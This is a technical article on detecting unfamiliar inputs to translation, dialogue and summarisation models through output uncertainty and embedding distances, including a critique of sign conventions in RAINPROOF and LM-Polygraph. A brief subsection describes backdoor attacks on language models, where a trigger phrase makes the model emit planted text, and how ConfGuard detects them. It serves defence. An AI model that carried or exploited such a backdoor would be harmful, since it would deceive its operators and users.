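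| | Average Rényi divergence (α = 0.5) | Average Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 4.52 | 0.93 |
| Sentence B | 5.14 | 0.50 |

B is further from uniform by Rényi divergence, but A is further by Fisher–Rao distance. Fisher–Rao distance can't exceed 1, so one very peaked step can't compensate for a flat one.

### Comparing an output with a reference set

To build the reference set, the operator runs the model on in-distribution inputs. For each generated sentence, the operator averages the next-token distributions over all steps and stores the result, which Darrin and colleagues call a bag of distributions. A new input gets the same treatment. Its score is the divergence from the closest stored distribution:

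score(x) = min D_α(r ‖ p̄(x)), taken over all r in the reference set,

where p̄(x) is the averaged distribution of the new output. Finding the closest member of a set in this way is called information projection.

This version averages the distributions, while the version without references averages the scores. Three sentences of two steps each, with a vocabulary of four tokens, show the difference. The divergences in the table are the same for every positive α.

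| Sentence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Average divergence from uniform | Averaged distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.386 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| B | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.693 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.386 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |

A and B have the same averaged distribution, although the model is certain at every step of A and undecided at every step of B. In C the model is as certain as in A but chooses different tokens. A and C have the same average divergence from uniform, because this score ignores which tokens receive the probability. Comparing C with a reference set that contained outputs like A would show that C is unusual.

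The averaged distribution therefore reflects which tokens the model gave probability to more than it reflects the model's uncertainty. This may explain why it helps detect OOD inputs when there is a reference set, but failed to detect them when scored against the uniform distribution.

Averaging also saves memory. Keeping every step would require storing one distribution per generated token, and comparing outputs step by step would require a separate reference set for each position. Darrin and colleagues found little benefit from more than about 1,200 reference sentences. Even with one averaged distribution per sentence, a vocabulary of 50,000 means storing 60 million probabilities. Scoring one input took about 0.09 seconds, roughly 45 times as long as scoring without references.

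The closest reference sentence can help a person judge a warning. For the Catalan sentence "Austràlia no és Àustria", which the model translated almost correctly, the closest reference was "La vida no es fácil" (Life isn't easy), at a divergence of 0.82. For a sentence about working until ten at night, which the model left in Catalan, the closest was "Dar gato por liebre", a Spanish idiom about swindling, at 1.23. Darrin and colleagues suggest that the model performs better on inputs that resemble their closest reference, but they support this with only a handful of examples.

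### The LOFTER benchmark

Darrin and colleagues built a benchmark called LOFTER to test their detectors on translation and dialogue. For translation they used the Helsinki models, which are open-source and each handle a single language pair. The in-distribution inputs came mainly from Tatoeba, a collection of everyday sentences. Most of the test sets contain 3,000 sentences, but the Catalan one has 1,630 and the Afrikaans one 1,373.

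For the language shifts, RAINPROOF gave German, Spanish and Dutch models input in another language. Some of the language pairs are very close. For example, the Dutch sentence "Appelen zijn gewoonlijk groen, geel of rood" (Apples are usually green, yellow or red) becomes "Appels is gewoonlik groen, geel of rooi" in Afrikaans. The French sentences came from news articles, so they differed from the normal inputs in genre as well as language. The domain shifts kept the language but replaced ordinary text with medical documents or parliamentary proceedings.

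For dialogue, RAINPROOF used DialoGPT, a conversational model, further trained on MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations in which one person plays an automated assistant. The unfamiliar conversations included telephone calls, work meetings, small talk and acted emotional scenes.

Darrin and colleagues compared RAINPROOF with likelihood, maximum probability, Mahalanobis distance and an energy score. The energy score is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, multiplied by the temperature and averaged over the steps. It measures the overall size of the logits before the softmax. They also trained the translation models further on development data to make the likelihood detector a stronger baseline.

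### Detection results

The table gives Darrin and colleagues' average results for each kind of shift, with AUROC first and the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate second. The detectors listed above Mahalanobis distance need no stored examples unless a reference set is mentioned in their row.

| Detector | Language shifts | Domain shifts | Dialogue shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence from uniform | 0.95 / 0.25 | 0.85 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.64 |
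| Fisher–Rao distance from uniform | 0.93 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.68 |
| Energy | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.76 |
| Maximum probability | 0.87 / 0.44 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| Likelihood | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.95 |
| Rényi divergence, reference set | 0.88 / 0.34 | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| Fisher–Rao distance, reference set | 0.88 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
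| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 / 0.26 | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.55 |

Rényi divergence without a reference set did better on all three shifts than every baseline that also works without one. The false positive rates are still high. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar conversations, an operator would have to interrupt 64% of the normal ones, or 52% with a reference set.

COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality without a reference translation, reached an AUROC of only 0.71 on language shifts and 0.73 on domain shifts. An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a bad translation, so a model that estimates quality well may still be poor at detecting OOD inputs.

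The average for language shifts combines easy and hard pairs. The next table gives the AUROC for each one.

| Model's input language | OOD language | Rényi, uniform | Rényi, reference set | Likelihood | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Dutch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| German | French | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Spanish | French | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Spanish | Portuguese | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
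| Spanish | Catalan | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Dutch | Afrikaans | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Both Rényi detectors separated Dutch from German almost perfectly, the same pair on which Xiao and colleagues found strong disagreement between translations. On the three closest pairs, the reference set made detection worse, although a vocabulary profile might seem well suited to spotting a foreign language. This is possibly because the sentences are short. A short sentence's profile depends heavily on its few words, so even a normal sentence's profile may be far from every stored profile.

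In dialogue, the reference set raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.86, but individual results varied. On MELD, a dataset of multi-party dialogue, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.85. On one version of the small-talk dataset DailyDialog, it fell from 0.87 to 0.72, while on two other versions it rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The way the conversations were prepared may therefore matter as much as their subject.

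Some of the averages also don't match the detailed results in the same paper. The six AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance in the table above average 0.81, compared with 0.92 in the summary, and the corresponding false positive rates average 0.53, compared with 0.26. For Rényi divergence, the four domain shifts average an AUROC of 0.81 and a false positive rate of 0.77, compared with 0.85 and 0.62 in the summary. In the detailed results, the Rényi score has a larger lead over Mahalanobis distance on language shifts and performs worse on domain shifts than in the summary.

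### BLOOMZ and NLLB

Each Helsinki model translates one language, so it is easy to tell which inputs are unfamiliar. Darrin and colleagues also tried two multilingual models. One was BLOOMZ, a general language model trained to follow instructions, which they asked to translate Tatoeba sentences into English. They treated German as OOD because the developers had not specifically trained the underlying BLOOM model on it.

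NLLB (No Language Left Behind) covers so many languages that an unfamiliar one is hard to find. It requires a token for the source language, so RAINPROOF instead tests it on sentences in a language that doesn't match the token. The table gives AUROC and false positive rate.

| Detector | BLOOMZ, German input | NLLB, wrong language token |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence from uniform | 0.58 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.95 |
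| Fisher–Rao distance from uniform | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 |
| Maximum probability | 0.59 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.80 |
| Likelihood | 0.54 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.59 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.89 |
| Rényi divergence, reference set | 0.71 / 0.80 | not reported |
| Fisher–Rao distance, reference set | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.54 / 0.93 |

On BLOOMZ, none of the detectors without a reference set did much better than chance. Using a reference set helped, but catching 95% of the German sentences would still have meant rejecting 80% of the normal ones. BLOOMZ may also have seen some German in its very large training set, even if its developers didn't include the language on purpose, so it is unclear how unfamiliar German was to the model.

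Darrin and colleagues argue that the NLLB inputs weren't really OOD, because the model had been trained on both languages and only the combination of sentence and language token was wrong. That is a reasonable explanation of why a detector of unfamiliar inputs failed, though they offer it after seeing the result. An operator whose users select the wrong source language would still want a warning, and likelihood would be the better score for that.

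A third test suggests that model size alone isn't the problem. On a large Russian–German translation system that Facebook entered in the 2019 WMT competition, Rényi divergence reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.47 for likelihood and 0.62 for Mahalanobis distance. Adding the reference set to Rényi divergence raised its AUROC only slightly, to 0.74.

### What filtering does to translation quality

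A detector that is good at recognising unfamiliar inputs can still make a translation service worse by removing sentences that the model translates well. Darrin and colleagues therefore applied their 80% threshold to each detector and measured the BLEU score (0 to 100, higher is better) of the translations that passed.

| Detector | Normal sentences removed | OOD sentences removed | All sentences removed | BLEU, normal | BLEU, OOD | BLEU, all |
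|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53.7 | 30.8 | 48.1 |
| Rényi, uniform | 19.9% | 62.1% | 31.8% | 56.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Fisher–Rao, uniform | 17.6% | 46.1% | 24.9% | 57.1 | 34.7 | 54.9 |
| Likelihood | 19.0% | 44.4% | 25.5% | 58.1 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
| Maximum probability | 18.4% | 38.5% | 25.8% | 52.2 | 26.7 | 46.5 |
| Rényi, reference set | 19.2% | 60.1% | 32.0% | 53.9 | 31.1 | 51.0 |
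| Mahalanobis | 20.0% | 61.4% | 33.5% | 53.7 | 31.9 | 50.4 |

Darrin and colleagues conclude that the Rényi score "provides the best combination of OOD detection performance and system performance improvements". The averages support only part of this. The Rényi score removes the most OOD sentences, but filtering by likelihood leaves better translations overall and discards fewer sentences. Fisher–Rao distance also leaves slightly better translations than the Rényi score and discards slightly fewer sentences.

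A filter can raise average quality by removing more of the OOD sentences, which the model translates worse on average, or by removing bad translations within the in-distribution and OOD groups. The unfiltered averages imply that about three quarters of the sentences were in-distribution. If each filter had removed as many sentences from each group as it did, but at random, overall BLEU would have risen to roughly 50.6 for the Rényi score and 49.5 for likelihood. So likelihood gained less than the Rényi score from changing the mix and more from finding bad translations. For Mahalanobis distance, almost the whole gain came from changing the mix.

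The claim is better supported for language shifts alone, where the Rényi score removed 83% of the OOD sentences and raised overall BLEU from 50.1 to 61.6, while likelihood removed 65% and raised it to 59.7. The difference was clearest for Portuguese. The Rényi score removed 93% of the Portuguese sentences, and BLEU on those that passed rose from 15.4 to 38.0. Likelihood removed 61%, and BLEU on the rest fell slightly to 14.7.

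On domain shifts the order is reversed. Likelihood raised overall BLEU from 46.2 to 50.9 by discarding 21% of the sentences, while the Rényi score raised it to only 48.0 by discarding 28%. Removing unfamiliar text is less useful here because the models often translate it well. The Spanish model scored 59.4 on medical text, close to its 59.6 on ordinary sentences. The German model scored 52.2 on medical text, compared with 34.1 on the news sentences that served as its normal input.

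In such a case, an effective OOD detector can lower the average quality of the translations it keeps. The reference-set version of the Rényi score removed 95% of the Spanish medical sentences, and BLEU on the remaining ones fell from 59.4 to 44.5. The version without references removed only 20% of the medical sentences, compared with 18% of normal text, and BLEU on the remaining medical sentences rose to 64.1.

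For German medical text, the version without references removed 20% of the normal sentences and 7% of the OOD ones. A detector with those rates can't have an AUROC above 0.81, yet the paper reports 0.86 for the same pair. The removal rates and the reported AUROC can't come from the same score with the same settings and direction, and the paper's sign conventions do conflict.

Darrin and colleagues also argue against likelihood because, they report, high likelihood goes with good translations on normal inputs but bad ones on OOD inputs, so a likelihood filter would keep the wrong OOD sentences. This is true when they measure quality with BERTScore, which compares word embeddings and gives correlations of 0.25 on normal inputs and −0.23 on OOD inputs. On OOD inputs, the correlation is close to zero with BLEU (0.06) and positive with COMET, a trained quality model (0.23). On domain shifts alone,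 likelihood correlates with BERTScore about equally in both groups (0.50 and 0.48). The argument therefore applies mainly to language shifts, and even there it depends on the quality measure.

The strongest evidence for RAINPROOF comes from a stricter threshold that lets 99% of normal sentences pass. This setting is closer to practice, because few services could tolerate rejecting a fifth of their ordinary traffic.

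| Detector, with 99% of normal sentences kept | OOD sentences removed, language shifts | BLEU, language shifts | OOD sentences removed, domain shifts | BLEU, domain shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.9 | 0% | 45.3 |
| Rényi, uniform | 34.5% | 49.2 | 5.5% | 45.8 |
| Fisher–Rao, uniform | 37.0% | 49.7 | 7.2% | 45.7 |
| Likelihood | 18.4% | 46.2 | 1.9% | 45.6 |

At this threshold, both RAINPROOF scores removed about twice as many foreign-language sentences as likelihood did, and the remaining translations were clearly better. Fisher–Rao distance did slightly better than Rényi divergence on language shifts. On domain shifts, likelihood and the two RAINPROOF scores each changed the average by at most half a point, while maximum probability lowered it from 45.3 to 43.5.

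### Later use

Later papers use the two scores for other purposes. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) includes both among its uncertainty measures for adaptive retrieval, in which a system decides for each question whether to look up documents before answering. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses them to study hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. For the Fisher–Rao distance, it keeps Darrin and colleagues' temperature of 2 but reverses the sign, so that flatter distributions count as more uncertain.

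Both applications differ from the LOFTER experiments. A score that detects Portuguese in a Spanish translation system may not detect a false answer to an ordinary question, and a temperature that worked for small translation models may not work for a large language model.

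## Whether high or low entropy marks the anomaly

An unfamiliar input could make a model's next-token distributions either flatter or more peaked than usual. Darrin and colleagues flag an input when its average divergence from uniform is high, meaning the distributions are peaked. The opposite rule seems more natural, because a model with no good continuation should spread its probability over many tokens. Taken literally, their rule flags a Catalan sentence because the Spanish model's next-token distributions are too peaked.

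Darrin and colleagues reason that an OOD input should push the model's output distributions far from "normality", and they use the uniform distribution as the standard for it. But a working translation model produces distributions far from uniform even on familiar text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform output would have an entropy of 10.8 nats per token, while GPT-2's own text has about 4.1. They also describe the score as the model's average uncertainty per token, although by their formula the score is highest when the model has no uncertainty.

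### Conflicting definitions in the RAINPROOF paper

Several other definitions in the paper imply the opposite of the decision rule. In the table, "negentropy" is Darrin and colleagues' term for the divergence from the uniform distribution.

| Part of the paper | What a high score means there |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | OOD |
| True and false positive rates | OOD |
| Introduction, which calls negentropy a measure of normality | Normal |
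| Definition of AUROC | Normal |
| Definition of the precision–recall curve | Normal |
| Formula for the Mahalanobis score, which falls as the distance grows | Normal |

Darrin and colleagues' definition of AUROC contradicts the curve it describes. They draw the curve by counting the inputs that score above each threshold, which treats high scores as OOD, but the definition has the normal input scoring higher than the OOD one.

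The reversed inequalities affect what the results mean. On language shifts, the Rényi version of the score reached an average AUROC of 0.95. This could mean that the model was usually more certain on foreign input than on normal input, if the experiments followed the decision rule, or that it was usually less certain, if they followed the written definition of AUROC.

The paper's correlations between scores and translation quality give some indirect evidence. On normal inputs in the domain-shift tests, the likelihood score has a correlation of −0.45 with BLEU. Darrin and colleagues define that score as the sum of the surprisals, so less probable outputs tend to be worse translations, as expected. The correlations for the Rényi and Fisher–Rao scores are −0.22 and −0.26. If these two scores were computed according to their formulas, more peaked distributions go with worse translations of ordinary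 text. A simpler explanation is that the scores used for these correlations have the opposite sign from the formulas and are high when the distributions are flat.

The removal rates and the AUROC for German medical text don't match, which also suggests a reversed sign somewhere. The filter could have flagged text at one end of the entropy range while the AUROC calculation treated the other end as anomalous. Neither clue is conclusive, and the published text doesn't establish which direction the experiments used.

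Results for token entropy also can't show whether a high or low Rényi score marks the anomaly, because at α = 0.5 the Rényi score depends so much on unlikely tokens that it can disagree with entropy about which of two steps is more certain. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 at the first step and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the rest of a 50,000-token vocabulary, then splits the probability evenly between two tokens at the second. The first step is more certain by entropy but less certain by the Rényi score.

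| Step | Token entropy | Rényi divergence from uniform (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.16 | 4.52 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.69 | 10.13 |

The step with the 0.99 token has lower token entropy, but it is much closer to uniform when measured by Rényi divergence. An unfamiliar input could therefore raise the probability of both the top token and thousands of unlikely ones. The model's output would then be too certain by token entropy and too uncertain by Rényi divergence.

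### RenyiNeg and SelfCertainty in LM-Polygraph

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg* contains a working version of the score, called RenyiNeg. Its developers adapted it from Todd, Darrin's own toolkit for detecting OOD text. For each generated sentence, the code does the following:

1. It divides the log-probabilities of every step by the temperature, which is 2 by default, and applies the softmax again.
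2. It raises each probability to the power α, which is 0.5 by default, adds up the results and takes the logarithm of the sum.
3. It subtracts (α − 1) log n, where n is the size of the vocabulary.
4. It divides by α − 1 and averages over the steps.

For a single step this gives

log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (α − 1) − log n.

The Rényi divergence from uniform has the same first term but adds log n where the code subtracts it, so the code returns the divergence minus 2 log n. At α = 0.5, the result is −log n when one token has all the probability and −2 log n when the distribution is uniform. For a vocabulary of 50,000, these values are −10.8 and −21.6.

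RenyiNeg therefore rises as the model becomes more certain. But the comment in the code says that higher values indicate more uncertain samples, and LM-Polygraph's documentation page, *lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg module*, also describes the result as an estimate of uncertainty. A user who relies on this description and rejects the outputs with the highest values will reject the most confident ones first. If RenyiNeg does badly in a comparison of uncertainty measures, the cause may be its sign rather than the measure itself.

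The library has the same contradiction as Darrin and colleagues' paper. Its code uses the direction of their formula, but its documentation describes the score as uncertainty, as the paper does.

The extra 2 log n is the same for every sentence from one model, so it doesn't change their ranking. It does make thresholds harder to transfer. The code handles α = 1 in a separate branch, which adds log n correctly, so changing α from 0.999 to 1 would leave the divergence almost unchanged but raise every returned value by about 21.6 nats. The constant also differs between models with different vocabulary sizes.

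The same library handles the sign correctly in a related measure, self-certainty, which researchers use to choose among a reasoning model's answers. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.self_certainty* computes the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution, averages it over the steps and negates the average, so higher values mean more uncertainty. The next table gives the output of both functions at their default settings for single steps with a vocabulary of four tokens.

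| Next-token distribution | Rényi divergence from uniform | RenyiNeg returns | SelfCertainty returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.310 | −2.462 | −2.075 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.054 | −2.719 | −0.430 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | −2.773 | 0 |

As the distribution flattens, RenyiNeg falls and SelfCertainty rises, although the documentation gives both the same interpretation.

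SelfCertainty can score a completely certain step as maximally uncertain when the distribution is truncated. The code discards tokens with probability zero and counts only the remaining ones as the vocabulary. If truncation leaves a single token, the function returns 0, which is its highest possible value and the same result it gives for a uniform distribution.

Sign conventions also conflict elsewhere. In the documentation of Cleanlab, a library for finding problems in datasets, two outlier scores for classifiers move in opposite directions. As written, the "entropy" score rises as the class probabilities spread out, while the "least_confidence" score, which is the maximum probability, falls. The measure in CVS Health's *Normalized Semantic Negentropy*, which compares the meanings of several answers to one prompt, is designed to increase with confidence. Before setting a threshold, an operator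 can check any implementation by comparing its scores for a very peaked distribution and a uniform one.

### Copying the input

A correct sign in the code does not determine how unfamiliar inputs affect a model. Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier note in *PyTorch-OOD* that neural networks sometimes make badly wrong predictions with high confidence on such inputs. In text generation, this can happen when the model copies its input.

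Translation models can learn from their training data to copy the source sentence instead of translating it. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott and colleagues (2018) traced this behaviour to training pairs in which the translation is a copy of the source. Once a model has copied a few words, the next word of the source is an obvious continuation, which would explain the low entropy that Malinin and Gales measured on French input.

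Darrin and colleagues print fourteen outputs of their Spanish–English model on Catalan sentences:

- Three repeat the input exactly, including "Això et posarà en perill" (That'll put you in danger).
- Three copy it with only a letter or some accents changed.
- Six mix Catalan and English, as in "Ell m'ha dit that the seva house was haunted".
- One is a long run of the letter a.
- One is entirely in English, but wrong.

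The samples come with BLEU scores but no entropies. The exact copies and the mixtures probably differ in entropy. In a mixture, the model keeps switching between copying and translating, and at each switch it may give substantial probability to both the Catalan word and its English translation. If so, a single foreign language produces some outputs with unusually low entropy and others with unusually high entropy.

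### Repetition loops

The run of the letter a is a repetition loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that a model gives a repeated phrase a higher probability with each repetition. Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, described the same self-reinforcing effect for whole sentences. After enough repetitions, the next token is nearly certain, so the entropy at each step is close to zero.

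A loop usually starts after some other text, so its effect on the average depends on when the software stops it. Suppose normal sentences average between 0.15 and 1.3 nats per token, and a model confused by its input writes ten tokens at 2 nats each, then starts a loop at 0.01 nats per token. The average is above the normal range if the software stops the loop within 5 tokens, inside the range if it stops the loop after 6 to 132 tokens, and below the range if the loop runs longer.

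| Tokens in the loop | Total length | Average token entropy | Compared with normal sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1.34 | Too high |
| 20 | 30 | 0.67 | Normal |
| 190 | 200 | 0.11 | Too low |

The failure is the same in all three rows. If the software limits outputs to 30 tokens, the average looks normal, so neither a high nor a low threshold will catch the loop. A direct check for repeated text would catch it. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper uses such a check, based on how well the output compresses, alongside its probability threshold.

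### Backdoored models

An attack can also cause abnormal certainty. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that a trigger, such as a rare phrase, makes the model produce a text the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing may not reveal the backdoor.

*ConfGuard* (2025) is a method for detecting backdoor attacks. A backdoored model assigns unusually high probabilities to consecutive tokens of the planted text, and ConfGuard checks for this pattern in a short sliding window of tokens as the model generates its output.

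Averaging over a window suits this task better than averaging over the whole output. If a 60-token answer contains a planted text of 12 tokens with almost no entropy, and the other 48 tokens average 0.7 nats, the overall average is 0.56, which would be ordinary for most models. The average over a window that covers the planted text is near zero. Some harmless texts, such as famous quotations, licence notices and standard code, also contain long runs of near-certain tokens, so the detector has to be calibrated on normal outputs that include them.

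A triggered input is an anomaly for the operator, but it isn't out-of-distribution in the usual sense, because the attacker put the trigger into the training data. The model's entropy is low because it has learned exactly what to write. Better estimates of knowledge uncertainty wouldn't help, since several models trained on the same poisoned data should all predict the planted text.

### Why an AUROC near 0.5 can be misleading

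Using AUROC assumes that anomalies score on one side of the normal range. If some score above it and others below, their effects on AUROC can offset each other, leaving it close to the chance level of 0.5 even when the score shifts strongly for both groups.

In the English–German results of Malinin and Gales, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.822 on shuffled English and 0.264 on French when high entropy was taken as the sign of an anomaly. Shuffling usually raised entropy, and French usually lowered it. For an equal mixture of the two, compared with the same normal sentences, the AUROC is the mean of these values, 0.543. A researcher who saw only the combined figure might wrongly conclude that entropy barely responds to unfamiliar text.

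Reporting each kind of input separately solves the problem in this case, but not when one kind has both effects, as Catalan may. A better check is to find the values that cut off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of normal scores, then count how many OOD inputs lie beyond each. If the score has no connection with unfamiliarity, about 5% of the OOD inputs should lie beyond each value. If 40% lie below the lower value and 40% above the upper one, the score is informative and the problem is only that the test is one-sided.

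### Testing both sides of the normal range

An operator who doesn't know whether anomalies will have high or low entropy can flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. As with a one-sided threshold, setting these two thresholds requires only normal inputs.

The ten Spanish sentences again have average entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5. This time the model copies ten of the twenty Catalan sentences, all with an entropy below 0.1, and garbles the other ten. Four of the garbled sentences have entropies between 0.8 and 1.1, and six have entropies above 1.5. If high entropy marks the anomaly, 92 of the 200 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.46. Each test in the table flags two of the ten Spanish sentences.

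| Flagged entropies | Copied Catalan caught | Garbled Catalan caught | All Catalan caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| Below 0.25 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Below 0.15 or above 1.3 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% |

The two-sided test catches more Catalan but misses four garbled sentences that the high threshold alone would have caught, because the operator has to raise that threshold to offset false alarms at the lower end and keep their total number the same. If the model never copied its input, the two-sided test would only make detection worse.

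A two-sided test catches moderately fewer high-scoring OOD sentences than a one-sided test when there are many normal sentences and their scores follow a bell curve. At a 5% false alarm rate, the upper limit is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for a one-sided test and 1.96 for a two-sided test. If the OOD scores have the same spread but are centred two standard deviations higher, the two-sided test catches 52% of OOD sentences and the one-sided test catches 64%. If they are centred two standard deviations lower, the two-sided test still catches 52%, while the one-sided test catches almost none.

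Average entropies are unlikely to follow a bell curve, because they can't fall below zero and may have a long tail on the high side. The ten Spanish scores have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a lower limit two standard deviations below the mean would be negative, and no score could fall below it. Setting each limit to cut off a fixed share of the normal scores avoids this problem. An operator who expects more copying than garbling can also allow more of the false alarms at the lower end.

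The lower limit creates a new kind of false alarm. A short greeting or a sentence of mostly names may have one obvious translation, in which case low entropy suggests that the model is right. The score can't distinguish this from copying, but comparing the output with the input often can. If a Spanish–English system returns most of its input unchanged, and the unchanged words aren't names or numbers, it has probably failed to translate the sentence.

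Detectors that compare an output with a reference set don't require the operator to decide whether high or low entropy is anomalous. The reference-set version of RAINPROOF can flag an output whose probability distribution is either flatter or more peaked than the stored ones. But it did worse than the simple average of token-level uncertainty on the closest language pairs, so it isn't a general replacement for a two-sided test.

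## Summarisation: output uncertainty compared with distances between embeddings

An operator with access to a model's hidden states can directly measure how far an input lies from the training data. In summarisation, this distance detects unfamiliar texts much better than average token entropy does. But an unfamiliar text doesn't always lead to a bad summary, and on familiar texts, the output probabilities better indicate which summaries are bad.

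### Unfamiliar news and unfamiliar genres

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained PEGASUS, a model already pre-trained for summarisation, on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Their near-OOD inputs were news articles from other publishers, taken from a CNN and Daily Mail dataset and from Newsroom, which covers 38 publications. The far-OOD inputs were Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat conversations. Vocabulary overlap with the BBC training articles supports this division. Of the distinct words that appear in either the CNN and Daily Mail dataset or the training articles, 31% appear in both, compared with only 10% for the chats.

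The baseline was perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal, which ranks outputs in the same order as mean surprisal. The perplexities for familiar and unfamiliar articles overlapped heavily. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles even tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles, with an AUROC of 0.424.

One common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted", which the model produced for some CNN articles. This stock sentence may well be easy to predict once the model has started it, which would give it low perplexity, but Ren and colleagues don't report perplexity separately for these outputs.

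### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues' alternative compares the input with two collections of text, the training articles and general web pages. It works as follows:

1. Run the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, on 10,000 training articles. For each article, average the final-layer hidden states over all tokens to get one vector, the input embedding.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding z is MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training embeddings vary a lot.
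3. Do the same with 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, to get a background distance, MD₀(z).
4. Subtract the background distance: RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

A negative result suggests that the article resembles the training data, and a positive one suggests that it resembles general web text. Subtracting helps because some features are unusual in any collection, so they don't indicate a text's source.

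Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated. Among BBC articles, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Among web pages, the first has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, while the second still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Input | Embedding | Distance from BBC articles | Distance from web pages | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd BBC article | (0, 3) | 9 | 13 | −4 |
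| Forum post | (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 0.56 | 5.69 |

The plain distance ranks the BBC article as more anomalous than the forum post because the article's second number is extreme. That number is equally extreme for a web page, so its contribution cancels in the subtraction, and the relative distance ranks the forum post as more anomalous.

The same method works on output embeddings, which are averages of the hidden states of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the summary. Ren and colleagues fitted the in-distribution mean and covariance to human-written summaries, and the background ones to summaries that the model generated for web pages. This meant that nobody had to write summaries of the web pages, and they also expected flaws in the generated summaries to increase the contrast with the human-written ones.

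They also trained a logistic regression classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings. The next table gives the AUROC of each detector.

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Forums | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Perplexity, averaged over 10 dropout runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
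| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity detects a change of genre reasonably well but is almost useless for detecting a change of publisher. Using ten dropout runs takes ten times as long, and detection on CNN and the Daily Mail is still at chance.

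Ren and colleagues also trained an English–French translation model and tested it on nine other sets of text. Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 on all of them. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of at least 0.80 on every set except legal text, where it was 0.39. Failing to flag the legal text would have done little harm, because the model translated it better than any other set, including held-out sentences from its own training domain. The legal text also shared more words with the training data than any other set did.

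### Average token entropy on four kinds of text

Perplexity depends on the tokens that the model wrote, so these results don't show how average token entropy would have done. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) tested entropy, averaging it over the candidates from beam search. They trained separate summarisers on BBC news, emails with subject lines, debate arguments with their topics, and film reviews with a summary of the critics' consensus. They tested each model on the other three kinds of text, and on its own kind with the tokens in random order. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of average token entropy, followed by that of the Mahalanobis distance between input embeddings.

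| Training data | News | Emails | Debates | Film reviews | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | – | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Emails | 0.73 / 0.96 | – | 0.77 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 1.00 |
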